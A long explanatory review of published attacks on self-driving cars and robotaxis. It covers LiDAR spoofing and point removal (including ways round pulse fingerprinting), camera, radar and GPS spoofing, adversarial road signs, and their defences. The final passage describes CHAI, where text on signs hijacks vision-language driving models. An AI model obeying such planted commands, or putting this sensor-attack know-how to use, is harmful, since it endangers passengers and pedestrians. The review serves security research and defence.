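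Wan and colleagues also drove a real car past harmless objects outside its lane and ran the recorded sensor data through Autoware. In every frame, the software detected the objects correctly and produced a decision to stop. A person was driving, so the software never controlled the car. The team also didn't test the planners in commercial robotaxis, and PlanFuzz needs the planner's source code, which an outsider wouldn't normally have for a commercial car. But an attacker might find a similar flaw by noticing where robotaxis get stuck.

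Only one of the nine flaws looked like a coding mistake. The other eight came from excessive caution, such as too wide a safety margin or a poor guess about what a nearby road user would do. These are harder to fix, because a narrower margin might cause collisions that the current one prevents. Wan and colleagues suggest margins that shrink as the car slows down. A car could then creep past an object it is unsure about, which seems better than waiting behind it forever.

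### The cost of making cars harder to stop

A remote operator can tell a stuck car that the boxes beside the road are harmless. But operators cost money, and their number is limited. Tandon and colleagues mention a team of 70 on duty at any time, which may be enough for scattered problems but not for hundreds of cars that stop together, as in the San Francisco blackout. Kröger and Brettin also expect operators to make mistakes when they suddenly face a difficult decision after a long quiet period. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck near traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. It requested remote help twice, but the help made things worse, and the passenger lost more than ten minutes before a road crew sorted it out. If someone is standing in front of the car, an operator can do little except talk to them or call the police.

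A robotaxi's cameras film whoever blocks it, and the prospect of a fine should deter many pranksters, but not someone who wears a mask or who left a cone in the road before the car arrived. Prosecution also takes police time, and the cameras record everyone else who walks past. Millard-Ball describes a broader version of enforcement, in which cities put up fences, remove crossings and punish jaywalking more strictly. That would keep the cars moving but make life worse for everyone on foot. He also describes the opposite approach, in which cities give busy streets to pedestrians and cars drop people off at the edge of the area.

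The remaining reply is to make the cars more assertive. In *Sequential Chicken*, Fox and colleagues' model, a car that occasionally doesn't yield makes some pedestrians wait, which is enough for it to make progress. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) accepts that it would be unethical to program a car to hit people occasionally. It looks for milder penalties that a car could use more often, such as sounding its horn or coming uncomfortably close. These might work on pedestrians who are only impatient, but they would frighten more people and leave less room for error.

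Attackers are harder to deter than impatient pedestrians because they gain from the stop itself. Suppose someone values stopping the car as much as an hour of their own time, and still considers a collision as bad as losing a million seconds. To deter them, the car would have to drive into more than 0.36 percent of the people who blocked it, or about one in 280, compared with one in 200,000 for the impatient pedestrian in the table. No company could defend that policy, and it would not deter attackers who block the car with a cone instead of their bodies.

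There is also a legal objection. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* argues that an automated car should break traffic law only when necessary to avoid a collision. That rule would forbid bluffing at pedestrians to save a few seconds. It would also forbid driving over an empty pavement to get a passenger away from an assailant, so it may be too narrow.

### When stopping endangers the passenger

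Stopping can put a passenger in danger. If someone stands in front of a robotaxi to get at the person inside, as assailants have done, the car stays stopped to avoid hitting the attacker, which keeps the passenger there. A human driver could reverse, steer round the attacker or, in fear for their life, drive at them.

A car could safely do the first two whenever it has a clear path, and there is little reason not to program it to. Two attackers could defeat this by standing in front of the car and behind it. The company could then let an operator order the car to push forward at walking pace. At 5 km/h, a car has 1 percent of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h, but it can still knock someone down and crush them. The operator would have a few seconds of video to tell an assailant from a protester, a confused pedestrian or a plain-clothes police officer. The passenger could give the order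 faster, but might be the aggressor.

An attacker might also make the car take the passenger somewhere else. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, used changing images on the back of a vehicle ahead to lead a camera-based driving system off its route. On 34 of 39 simulated routes, the car ended up at a place the attacker had chosen. The attack is designed to keep the car driving smoothly and obeying traffic rules, so a system that looks for sudden braking or near collisions might not detect it.

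The car should be able to detect the diversion by comparing its position with its planned route. But stopping as soon as it detects the diversion could leave the passenger on a quiet street next to the attacker's vehicle. It may be safer for the car to warn the passenger, let the other vehicle get well ahead, and keep moving until it reaches somewhere busy.

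## What it takes to deceive each sensor

The four positions disagree partly about how much money, skill and proximity an attack on a sensor takes. If hiding a pedestrian from a moving car's LiDAR required a national laboratory, only a state could do it, and a carmaker might reasonably ignore the risk. The equipment used in published attacks costs far less, but most of it has worked only on particular sensors, often while they were stationary. LiDAR research provides the clearest record of attackers and manufacturers responding to each other, so it is the best guide to whether attacks are getting cheaper.

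### Adding false points to LiDAR data

A LiDAR registers almost any pulse of the right wavelength that arrives while its receiver is active. The earliest attackers replayed a sensor's own pulses, so they couldn't make a false object appear nearer than their equipment. Getting round that limit requires predicting the sensor's next pulse, which is possible with older LiDARs because they fire in a fixed sequence. In what researchers call a synchronised attack, the attacker detects one pulse, works out when the later ones will come, and times false echoes to match.

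Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, used a synchronised attack on the Velodyne VLP-16, an older spinning LiDAR with 16 lasers, to try to make Baidu's Apollo software detect an obstacle about five metres ahead on an empty road. Their false points covered only eight degrees of the horizontal view, which is too narrow for a vehicle that close, and none of the simple shapes they tried worked. They then used optimisation to search for arrangements of points that the software would mistake for an obstacle. This succeeded about 30 percent of the time, and about 75 percent when combined with broader sampling of arrangements. The search needed full access to the software. They showed the effect on driving only in Apollo's simulator, where the car braked sharply in one scenario and stayed at a traffic light indefinitely in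 the other.

Better equipment soon let attackers fake a whole vehicle instead of looking for a weakness in the software. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) reports that attackers could add about ten points to a VLP-16's data in 2017, 200 by 2020 and more than 6,000 by 2023. A vehicle close ahead produces about 2,000 points. Complete fakes also undermine defences like CARLO, which assume that a fake object will look incomplete.

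### Removing real objects

*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023) hid real pedestrians by exploiting two ordinary features of LiDAR. The sensor normally keeps only the strongest echo from each pulse. The sensor or the driving software then discards any echo from closer than a minimum distance, often less than a metre, because such echoes tend to come from rain or the car's own roof. The attacker sends a strong false echo that seems to come from within that distance. The sensor keeps it instead of the pedestrian's echo, and the minimum-distance filter then discards it, so the pedestrian is missing from the remaining data.

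In an indoor test, the team removed every point in a 45-degree sector of a VLP-16 lidar's scan. Outdoors, they removed pedestrians from the scan using equipment placed up to ten metres from the sensor. When the target vehicle was moving at 5 km/h, they removed 90 percent of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7 percent.

They also tested two defences. One looks for a false "shadow", an empty area in the LiDAR data with no object in front to cast it. It caught 91.2 percent of the attacks but also raised false alarms in 17.5 percent of normal cases, which is too many for a car. The other, which checks the horizontal directions of the points, caught every attack in the test data with almost no false alarms. Later removal attacks leave scattered points instead of a clean gap, so this result may not hold for them.

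### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

Synchronised attacks need a predictable sensor. Manufacturers have made newer LiDARs less predictable, mainly so that several can work near each other without interference. Timing randomisation varies the interval between measurements. Pulse fingerprinting appears to send a pair of pulses for each measurement, vary the gap between them, and accept only echoes with the same gap. Both features resemble the challenge-response defence described earlier. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) called randomised pulses probably the most appealing defence, because they are cheap and work quickly.

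Sato and colleagues' 2023 study covered nine LiDARs released between 2016 and 2021, five with random timing and one with fingerprinting. Synchronised attacks didn't work on the newer sensors. An attacker could still add points to some of them, but random timing scattered those points along the line of sight, with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres on one sensor and 110 metres on another. The team then simulated a fake vehicle with these errors. Five detection programs accepted the fake in 80 to 100 percent of cases without random timing, but their average acceptance rates fell to between 16 and 34 percent with it.

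The benefit of random timing depended heavily on the recordings used to train the detection software. One detector trained on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, accepted the fake vehicle every time despite the random timing. The same detector trained on Waymo's public recordings accepted it only 16 percent of the time. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which made it easy to fool with a fake car but hard to blind to a real one. The reverse was true of the Waymo version, so detectors face the same trade-off as fusion rules.

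To hide objects from the newer sensors, Sato and colleagues developed an attack that needs no synchronisation. The attacker floods the LiDAR with pulses that arrive more often than the sensor fires, so a false pulse falls into nearly every measurement. Each real point moves to a random distance, and the pedestrian's shape is lost in the noise. Random timing gives much less protection against this attack because the attacker doesn't need to predict when the sensor will fire. On one sensor with random timing, the attack removed about 80 percent of the points in an 82-degree sector. In an outdoor test, Apollo's software failed to detect five real vehicles for more than ten seconds.

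Fingerprinting did much better. The flood removed only 2 percent of the fingerprinted sensor's points, and a car with that sensor never hit the vehicle ahead in 70 simulated runs under attack. In 2023, fingerprinting looked like a good defense against removal attacks.

### A moving car, attacked from the roadside

Before 2025, attacks on a LiDAR moving toward the attacker had worked only at about walking pace. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on one approaching at 60 km/h, starting from 110 metres away.

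The main difficulty was aim, because being off by one degree means missing by 1.7 metres at 100 metres. Earlier systems tried to find the LiDAR in ordinary video, and when the team tested this method, it worked at five metres but failed at ten. Their own system detects the infrared light that the LiDAR emits, which appears as a bright spot in a suitable camera's image. A LiDAR can't easily avoid this tracking because it has to emit light to measure anything.

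On a closed road, a person drove the target car towards a pedestrian who stood beside the lane. The car carried a Livox Horizon, which has random timing but no fingerprint. During the attack, at 60 km/h, the detection software missed the pedestrian every time between 70 and 30 metres away, and 96 percent of the time between 30 and 20 metres. Without the attack, it found the pedestrian every time between 40 and 10 metres. Higher speeds didn't make the attack less effective. With the reaction time and braking in the earlier stopping-distance table, a car at 60 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop, so the software would usually have missed the pedestrian until it was too late to stop.

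The same team also found a way past fingerprinting. A flood of false pulses can match a fingerprint by coincidence. If the sensor accepts gaps within a tolerance window of length *w*, and the attacker's pulses come *T* apart, the chance of a match is roughly *w*/*T*, capped at 1. Faster pulses match more often, but they overheat the laser and weaken it until the real echo is stronger. The team's adaptive attack therefore fires the laser only while the LiDAR is scanning the object they want to hide. In stationary tests on two fingerprinted sensors, it removed 96 percent of the points in the target area from one and 100 percent from the other, compared with about 20 percent at best for a constant flood.

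The adaptive attack was less effective against a moving car. With a fingerprinted Hesai AT128 at 60 km/h, the software missed the pedestrian every time beyond 40 metres, but only half the time between 30 and 20 metres, about as often as with no attack. Sato and colleagues blame their receiver, which often failed to pick up the LiDAR's pulses, and they expect better equipment to help.

The team's parts cost about $2,300. Laboratory instruments and a laptop added about $11,400, although the team says much cheaper electronics could replace the most expensive instrument. A criminal group could afford this equipment but would have more trouble finding people who understand optics, fast electronics, tracking software and the particular LiDAR. The team also assumed a straight, flat road and a LiDAR at a known height.

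The team also attacked a small development vehicle that ran the open-source Autoware driving software and had an older LiDAR with neither defence. The vehicle normally stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car. Under attack, it drove into the inflatable at about 5 km/h. When the team added a false wall instead, the vehicle stopped in front of it and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

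Radio interference does not require precise aim, because it disturbs the LiDAR's electronics instead of its light detector. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) reports hiding a target from a moving VLP-16 with a success rate above 80 percent. But the vehicle was travelling at less than 10 km/h, and the attacker had to stay within four metres, which in practice means driving alongside or close behind.

### Stronger fingerprints

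Manufacturers could make fingerprints harder to match by using more pulses, but eye safety limits how much light a LiDAR can emit, and attackers don't have to respect that limit. Sato and colleagues explained in 2023 that dividing the same power among *N* pulses cuts a sensor's range to roughly 1/√*N* of the original. Using four pulses instead of one would reduce a 200-metre range to about 100 metres.

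*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype chip that adds randomness by varying the strength of two pulses as well as the time between them. The receiver accepts a pair of echoes only if their timing and the ratio of their strengths both match the transmitted pair. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses by the same proportion, so a genuine echo keeps the same ratio unless the receiver is overloaded.

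The team flooded the sensor while it measured a pedestrian 40 metres away. Every measurement failed without the new defence, and 73 percent succeeded with it. That may well be enough to keep the pedestrian visible, since Sato and colleagues found that an attacker in their road tests had to remove about 95 percent of a pedestrian's points to fool the detector completely. But Nonaka and colleagues only emulated the check, by scanning the scene twice at different laser strengths and applying the fingerprint to the recordings afterwards. They haven't yet shown the chip running the check in real time, and they didn't test the adaptive attack. An attacker who relays the sensor's own pulses would also preserve their gap and ratio, so that attack needs a separate defence.

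### Shifting the car's position

A car can also use LiDAR to find its position by matching each point cloud to a map or to earlier scans. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), Nagata, Koide and colleagues attacked this matching on a small ground vehicle. The attack's success depended heavily on location. A street with buildings on all sides is hard to attack because the vehicle can still match the buildings that the attacker's laser doesn't affect. An open area is easier, since the useful features may all lie in one direction. In simulation, attacks from a carefully chosen site produced errors more than 12 times as large as those from a random site.

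In the physical test, removing LiDAR points shifted the estimated position by between 4.2 and 8.4 metres, depending on the localisation software. A shift of 0.29 metres is enough for a car to touch the lane line on a local road. But the test vehicle relied on LiDAR alone. Nagata and colleagues suggest adding an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation without relying on outside signals. Zhang and colleagues expect this kind of attack to move the car only if LiDAR dominates the position estimate that combines data from several sensors.

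*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents a version of the attack that works in any surroundings, but only against a LiDAR with a known scan pattern. The paper describes randomised pulses as an effective defence against added points. Removed points are harder to defend against. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), neither random timing nor fingerprinting is enough to keep a car from missing pedestrians.

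### Cameras

Attackers deceive a camera by changing the light that reaches it, since it emits no pulses for them to imitate. The simplest method is to blind the camera. Petit and colleagues, in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015), blinded a driver-assistance camera in a laboratory with ordinary equipment. Sato and colleagues mention that Tesla's cars show an alert when all three front cameras stop working correctly. Overlapping cameras also help against blinding, because the attacker has to keep a light on each lens as the car approaches.

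Infrared light is harder for people nearby to notice than visible light, but many image sensors respond to wavelengths just beyond the visible range unless a filter blocks them. In *I Can See the Light* (2021), Wang and colleagues used off-the-shelf infrared lamps to create false traffic lights and other objects in camera images, and tested the attack on a Tesla Model 3 and another automated driving system. The lamps appeared magenta in the images, and the team proposed software that uses such features to detect infrared light.

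An attacker can also point an infrared laser at a road sign, which doesn't require hitting the camera lens of a moving car. In *Invisible Reflections* (2024), another paper led by Takami Sato, this caused sign-recognition software to misread signs in up to 100 percent of indoor trials with a stationary camera. Outdoors, with the camera on a moving vehicle, the success rate was at least 80.5 percent. All four cameras in the study were sensitive to infrared. A good infrared filter is the obvious countermeasure, but it also blocks light that might be useful at night. The team's detection method caught 96 percent of the attacks.

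An attacker can fool a car's camera with a projected image without knowing anything about the car's software. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi and colleagues projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, and a Tesla Model X on Autopilot slowed down for it. Projectors work poorly in bright sunlight, and a LiDAR would measure only flat road. For cars without LiDAR, Nassi and colleagues proposed software that checks whether an object's brightness, surface, depth and surroundings look right.

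The Perspective-Shift attack, presented at the VehicleSec symposium in 2026, requires the attacker to touch the camera, so it threatens parked cars and poorly guarded depots more than cars in traffic. A company can reduce the risk with locks, staff and a check of each camera's alignment before the car sets off. These measures would not stop an attack that uses a lamp at the roadside.

### Radar

To deceive a car's radar, an attacker usually has to send a false echo that follows the radar's own frequency sweep. A signal on the right frequency but with the wrong sweep pattern may add noise, but an attacker can't easily use it to make a false object appear at a chosen distance.

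In 2016, Yan, Xu and Liu reported jamming and spoofing the radar and ultrasonic sensors of a parked Tesla Model S. Ultrasonic sensors measure short distances with sound. Most later researchers who spoofed car radars assumed that the attacker already knew how the radar was configured.

*MadRadar* (Hunt and colleagues, 2024) removed that assumption. The attacker's equipment receives the signal of an unfamiliar radar, estimates its sweep in real time and transmits a matching signal. Hunt and colleagues showed that this could add false objects to the radar's output, hide real ones and make real ones appear in the wrong place. They used a prototype built on programmable radios and did not attack a production car. Random variation in the radar's sweep should make the attack harder, because the attacker would have to keep re-estimating it.

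An attacker can get around random variation in a radar's signal by reflecting the signal itself, because the reflection already contains any random change the radar made. *mmSpoof* (Vennam et al., 2023) tested this on commercial radars in driving scenarios, using a device that shifts the signal's frequency slightly before sending it back. Unlike a relayed LiDAR pulse, the reflected signal can also make an object appear nearer than the attacker, because the right frequency shift makes the radar calculate a shorter distance.

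Zhu and colleagues hid a car from radar using angled boards that transmit nothing, so defences that look for a foreign signal would not detect them. Tracking should catch a false radar object whose measured speed doesn't match the change in its distance, but a careful attacker can make the two agree.

### Satellite positioning

Signals from GPS satellites are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a small transmitter nearby can overpower them. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) recounts how false signals drew a yacht off its route in 2013, and mentions successful attacks on commercial civilian receivers. The yacht attack was a research demonstration, and the transmitter was on board.

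In *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us* (2018), Zeng and colleagues describe a portable GPS spoofer they built for about $223. In their driving simulator, 38 of 40 people followed false navigation instructions to the wrong place. In 2019, Regulus Cyber, a company that sells protection against spoofing, reported that false GPS signals had made a Tesla Model 3 leave a highway at the wrong point while it was steering itself. The company had put the transmitting antenna on the car's roof, which would be hard for a real attacker to do without the driver noticing.

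A robotaxi can reject a GPS reading that jumps three metres sideways in a tenth of a second, because its inertial sensor and wheels show no such movement. A slow drift is harder to catch because inertial sensors also have errors. If an accelerometer reads 0.02 metres per second squared too high, the position calculated from it will be off by ½ × 0.02 × *t*² metres after *t* seconds, which is one metre after ten seconds and 36 metres after a minute. An attacker who shifts the GPS position more slowly than that could stay within the sensor's error.

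Matching LiDAR or camera data to a map keeps inertial error from building up, as long as the match is good. *Drift with Devil* (Shen et al., 2020) tested an attack on software that combines GPS, LiDAR and inertial data, weighting each source by how reliable it seems. When the LiDAR match was uncertain, a false GPS position could gain so much weight that the software began to reject the correct LiDAR position as an outlier. In tests using simulated false GPS data on six recorded drives, the attack shifted the estimated position far enough that it would have sent the car off the road in at least 97 percent of attempts. A real attacker would also have to follow the car and keep track of its true position.

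Signed satellite signals are harder to forge, but an attacker may still be able to record genuine signals and replay them with a delay. For a car that already has a detailed map, the better protection is probably to limit how far GPS can shift the car's estimated position when the other sensors disagree.

### The sensors compared

In this table, "commercial vehicle" means a car that people can buy or a robotaxi in service. The entries refer to the attacks described above.

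| Sensor | Access needed | Expertise | Shown on a moving vehicle? | Shown on a commercial vehicle? | Known countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | Line of sight, up to 110 m for lasers; within 4 m for radio interference | High | Yes, at 60 km/h | No, only commercial LiDARs on test vehicles | Random timing against added points; stronger fingerprints against removal |
| Camera | Line of sight to the lens, or to the road or sign in front of it; contact for Perspective-Shift | Low for blinding, moderate for infrared light and projection | Yes | Yes, Tesla Models X and 3 | Infrared filters, fault alerts, comparison with other sensors |
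| Radar | Radio path to the antenna | High | Yes | Yes, a parked Tesla Model S | Varied sweeps, tracking over time |
| Satellite positioning | Radio range | Moderate | Yes | Yes, a Tesla Model 3 with the antenna on its roof | Inertial and wheel sensors, map matching, signed signals |

The column on commercial vehicles makes LiDAR look safer than the evidence warrants. Researchers can buy a Tesla but not a Waymo robotaxi, and Sato and colleagues noted in 2023 that Waymo's LiDARs weren't on the market either. The Tesla tests involved driver-assistance systems, with a person responsible for the car, and none of these teams attacked a robotaxi in service.

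Any given sensor becomes easier to attack over time. Attackers could inject only a few false points into a VLP-16 in 2017, but by 2023 it was almost completely vulnerable. Replacing it with a newer LiDAR makes attacks harder again, at least until somebody publishes a method that works on the new one, which took about two years for LiDARs that use fingerprinting. Cars often stay on the road much longer than that, so a manufacturer that can't upgrade its sensors should expect their protection to weaken during the car's life.

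### What extra resources buy

Money can remove some obstacles. In 2023, Sato and colleagues had almost no effect on an Ouster OS1-32 LiDAR because it used an uncommon wavelength and they had no suitable laser. A state could have such a laser made. It could also build several tracking systems and aim them at different LiDARs on the same car, which the researchers who ran the 60 km/h tests don't consider technically difficult. If the target's sensors aren't on sale, a state might steal a car to get them. With time, an attacker can also practise on a copy of the sensor and survey the target's route for places where the car's localisation is weak.

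A laser still needs a clear path to the sensor, and a passing lorry or a bend in the road can block it. At 60 km/h, a car takes 5.4 seconds to close from 110 metres to 20 metres, and an attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian has to keep the beam on the sensor for most of that time. Adding a false wall is easier, since a few frames may be enough to make the car brake hard.

Radio attacks need less precise aim, but a GPS transmitter strong enough to reach a distant car will also disturb other receivers nearby, possibly including those in phones, delivery vans and other cars. This makes it harder to attack one passenger without being noticed and gives the authorities more reports to work from.

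Ample resources don't guarantee that an attack stays secret either. Flooding a LiDAR fills part of its data with random points, a pattern that Sato and colleagues expect software to recognise without much difficulty. The car still wouldn't detect the pedestrian hidden by the attack, but it would have a reason to slow down. If it crashes anyway, the random points may remain in its recordings. Investigators who examined the raw LiDAR data could then find signs of an attack, even if a state had meant the death to look like a software fault.

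## Whether a deceived sensor leads to a crash

An attack can fool a car's detection software without changing what the car does. If the software misses a stop sign in half the frames, the car may still stop at the line because the other half give it enough warning. Much of the evidence on how often such mistakes affect driving comes from printed road signs, which researchers have argued about since 2017.

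### The 2017 dispute over stop signs

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a pattern that fools the software from one spot would probably fail from most others, because a moving car views a sign from a changing distance and angle. They added computed patterns to photographs of stop signs, printed them on office paper, and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres away to imitate full-size signs seen from a few metres. With one type of pattern, the detection program YOLO found altered signs 45 percent as often as unaltered ones at 0.5 metres, and 96 percent as often at 1.5 metres.

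This was weak evidence for such a confident title. At 1.5 metres, YOLO found only 28 percent of the unaltered signs, so there were few detections for the patterns to prevent. In a similar test on a sign classifier, one attack worked better from farther away. Lu and colleagues did leave open whether someone could make a pattern that worked from most viewpoints.

OpenAI soon produced a picture of a cat that software misclassified at many sizes and angles. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) then made robust patterns for road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, the sticker study that Schneier's blog discussed. They designed each pattern using images taken under varied conditions. A poster over the whole sign, or stickers resembling abstract art, made their classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign in every test condition. Stickers resembling graffiti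 had the same effect in two thirds of the conditions. The team had trained the classifier themselves on 17 types of sign and had full access to it.

In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran Evtimov and colleagues' images and videos through YOLO and another detector, Faster R-CNN. Both detected the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones.

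Their explanation was that a classifier only has to label a picture already cropped to the sign, while a detector first has to find the sign in the whole scene. The box the detector draws rarely fits exactly, so the pattern appears at shifting positions and sizes inside it. Tight cropping also removes much of the effect of distance and angle, which the two sides disagreed about.

The objection was sound, but physical attacks on detectors soon followed. In December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), who had also co-written both earlier papers, published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They had made physical signs that fooled YOLO and Faster R-CNN, although the changes had to be large. This showed that printed patterns could fool a detector, but did not establish whether a car would then drive through a junction.

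### From a missed sign to a missed stop

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether fooling a stop-sign detector makes a car run the sign in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They printed full-size stop signs carrying published attack patterns, filmed them from the road at distances of 45 to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector found the sign. They then put those detection rates into a driving simulator, where a complete driving system tracked the sign, planned a stop and braked. At 25, 30 and 35 mph, none of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car cross the stop line, even though the best attack had an average success rate of 71.2 percent against the detector alone.

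That average is misleading because it covers nine distance ranges, and in the five farthest, the detector couldn't find an ordinary stop sign either. The attack lowered the detection rate only within ten metres of the sign, but a car travelling at 30 mph has to start braking about 15 metres away.

Tracking also helped the car. With the settings in Baidu's Apollo software, a tracker accepts an object after four detections in a row and drops it only after six misses in a row. The car still detected one of the altered signs in 90 percent of frames between 15 and 20 metres. If misses were independent, the chance of any given six frames in a row all being misses would be about one in a million.

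Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that affect the car's behaviour, from the farthest point at which the software can detect the sign to the point where the car has to brake. The car ran the stop sign in an average of about 70 percent of simulated runs. Against one detector, the redesigned attack succeeded in all ten runs at 35 mph but in only one of ten at 25 mph, and that one success required a further change to the pattern. A faster car has to start braking farther from the sign, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide.

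One of the original attacks also made the car run the stop sign in an average of 18 percent of runs across six combinations of tracker settings and braking force, but only when the car braked gently. The team also tested a patterned T-shirt that an earlier team had designed to hide pedestrians. In simulation, the original shirt led to a collision in about 47 percent of runs, and the redesigned one in about 82 percent. A failed attack on a stop sign is therefore weak evidence that a car would detect a disguised pedestrian.

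### Printed signs tested on cars people can buy

All the redesigned attacks relied on full access to the detector. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) measured how often patterns designed on substitute software also work on real cars. The paper shares several authors with the simulator study.

Researchers borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024, each with a camera system that displays road signs to the driver. They name five models, including a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Camry, but don't say which four they tested. They reproduced three published attacks designed to hide signs and made two versions of each, one with each of two substitute programs. They tested these six versions on every sign that each car could recognise, for a total of 30 combinations. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display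 the sign when it should have.

| Car | Sign | Attacks that worked, out of six | Remembers a sign after it disappears? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | Stop | 0 | No |
| Car 2 | Stop | 2 | Yes |
| Car 2 | Speed limit | 0 | Yes |
| Car 3 | Speed limit | 0 | Yes |
| Car 4 | Speed limit | 0 | Yes |

Only two combinations (6.67 percent) worked, whereas the original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6 percent when they moved attacks from one program to another. The reported rates were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8 percent, failed on every car, although its original paper reported that it had fooled a commercial vehicle. One of the two successes came from an attack with a reported rate of only 18.9 percent.

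The two successful attacks each worked in all three of their runs, but three runs are weak evidence of reliability. An attack that works only 40 percent of the time would still succeed in all three about once in every 16 sets. Three failures are equally weak evidence about any single combination. The overall result is more convincing because 84 of the 90 runs failed.

The test conditions were also narrow. The team drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They measured what the dashboard displayed, not whether the car braked, and a person was driving throughout.

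### Why remembering a sign changes the odds

Wang and colleagues think the low success rate may be partly due to what they call spatial memorisation. They showed each stationary car a sign for between one and three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. An ordinary tracker usually drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it.

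To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. To make the car accept a fake sign, an attack has to succeed only once. If there are *n* independent moments and the attack works with probability *p* at each, the overall chances are

hiding a real sign: *pⁿ*

faking a sign: 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

The table compares an attack that has a 90 percent chance of hiding a sign at each moment with one that has only a 10 percent chance of faking a sign.

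| Detection moments | Hiding attack, 90% per moment | Fake sign, 10% per moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

Over 20 moments, the weak attack succeeds about seven times as often as the strong one. A hiding attack would need a 96.6 percent chance of working at each moment to succeed on half of all approaches.

Real detection moments aren't independent, though. A pattern that fools the software from 20 metres away will probably also fool it from 19. If the results at all 20 moments were perfectly correlated, the hiding attack would succeed 90 percent of the time and the fake sign 10 percent, as in the first row. The true figures should lie between the first and last rows.

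The number of moments also depends on speed. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four seconds at 30 mph. Wang and colleagues used between two and five moments in their calculations for normal driving. A car has more chances to detect the sign in a slow test, so some attacks that failed in the car park might work on a road.

When the team applied this reasoning to the three hiding attacks, average success rates fell from 57, 87 and 48 percent to 7, 45 and 5 percent for attackers with full access to the detectors. Without access, the average fell from 39 to 13 percent. A fake-sign attack from one of the same papers had a success rate of 64 percent without access. Wang and colleagues didn't test fake signs on the commercial cars, so their low overall rate excludes what may be the easier attack.

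Memorisation can't fully explain the results on real cars. Car 1 had no such memory and still resisted all six attacks, while Car 2 had it and was the only car fooled. Differences between the substitute programs and the cars' own software probably mattered too, but the manufacturers keep that software secret.

Having the car remember signs makes it harder for an attacker to hide real ones but easier to stop the car. Fusion rules that let any one sensor trigger the brakes involve the same trade-off.

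### Following an error through the software

A false object has to meet more conditions than a false sign before it affects the car, because the software also estimates where the object is and where it is going. Zhang and colleagues set out these conditions in their System Error Propagation Graph, which runs from a physical attack, through errors in the car's software, to a physical result such as hard braking or a collision. At each link, the error must meet a condition to go further. The conditions concern how precisely the attacker controls the error, how many frames it lasts, whether it moves, and how close to the car it appears.

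Zhang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who uses false LiDAR points to make a car brake for a vehicle that isn't there. In the direct route, the detection software accepts the points as a vehicle just in front of the car, and the planner brakes hard. But current LiDAR attacks can seldom make a false vehicle appear that close when used against modern sensors.

The longer route starts with a false vehicle farther away.

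1. The attacker adds points that move from frame to frame as a real vehicle would.
2. The false LiDAR data outweighs the camera data in the fusion software, which then reports a vehicle.
3. The false vehicle appears in enough frames for the tracker to follow it. It doesn't have to appear in all of them, because the tracker fills in the gaps.
4. The prediction software, which needs a continuous track, extends the vehicle's path until it conflicts with the car's own.
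5. The planner brakes hard to avoid a collision that it expects within moments.

Zhang and colleagues consider this route more feasible. The tracker protected the simulated car from a hidden stop sign, but here it helps the attacker by turning an unreliable phantom into a steady one. Even if every step works, the car brakes hard, and a crash also requires a driver behind who is too close or too slow to react.

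The graph shows which conditions an attack has to meet, but not how likely it is to meet them. That likelihood matters, because if each of the five steps above worked 80 percent of the time, independently, the whole attack would work only about a third of the time. Two experts drew a version for each attack by hand and then settled their differences, and the ratings are coarse, mostly low, medium or high. The graph also covers only errors that start with a sensor, so it leaves out cases like those PlanFuzz found, where the planner stops for harmless objects that the sensors reported correctly.

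### Driving models that read signs

Zhang and colleagues' graph assumes separate stages for detection, tracking, prediction and planning. Some newer driving systems instead use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text. Such a model may cope better with unusual scenes because it can reason about them, but it can also read instructions that an attacker has placed in the scene.

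Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) exploited this in *CHAI*, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI". Their signs carry ordinary words such as "proceed" instead of patterns that mean nothing to people. A second language model suggests phrases, and an optimisation program chooses among them and adjusts the sign's colours. The attacker doesn't need access to the target model's internal workings, but must query it many times and know the instructions its developers gave it.

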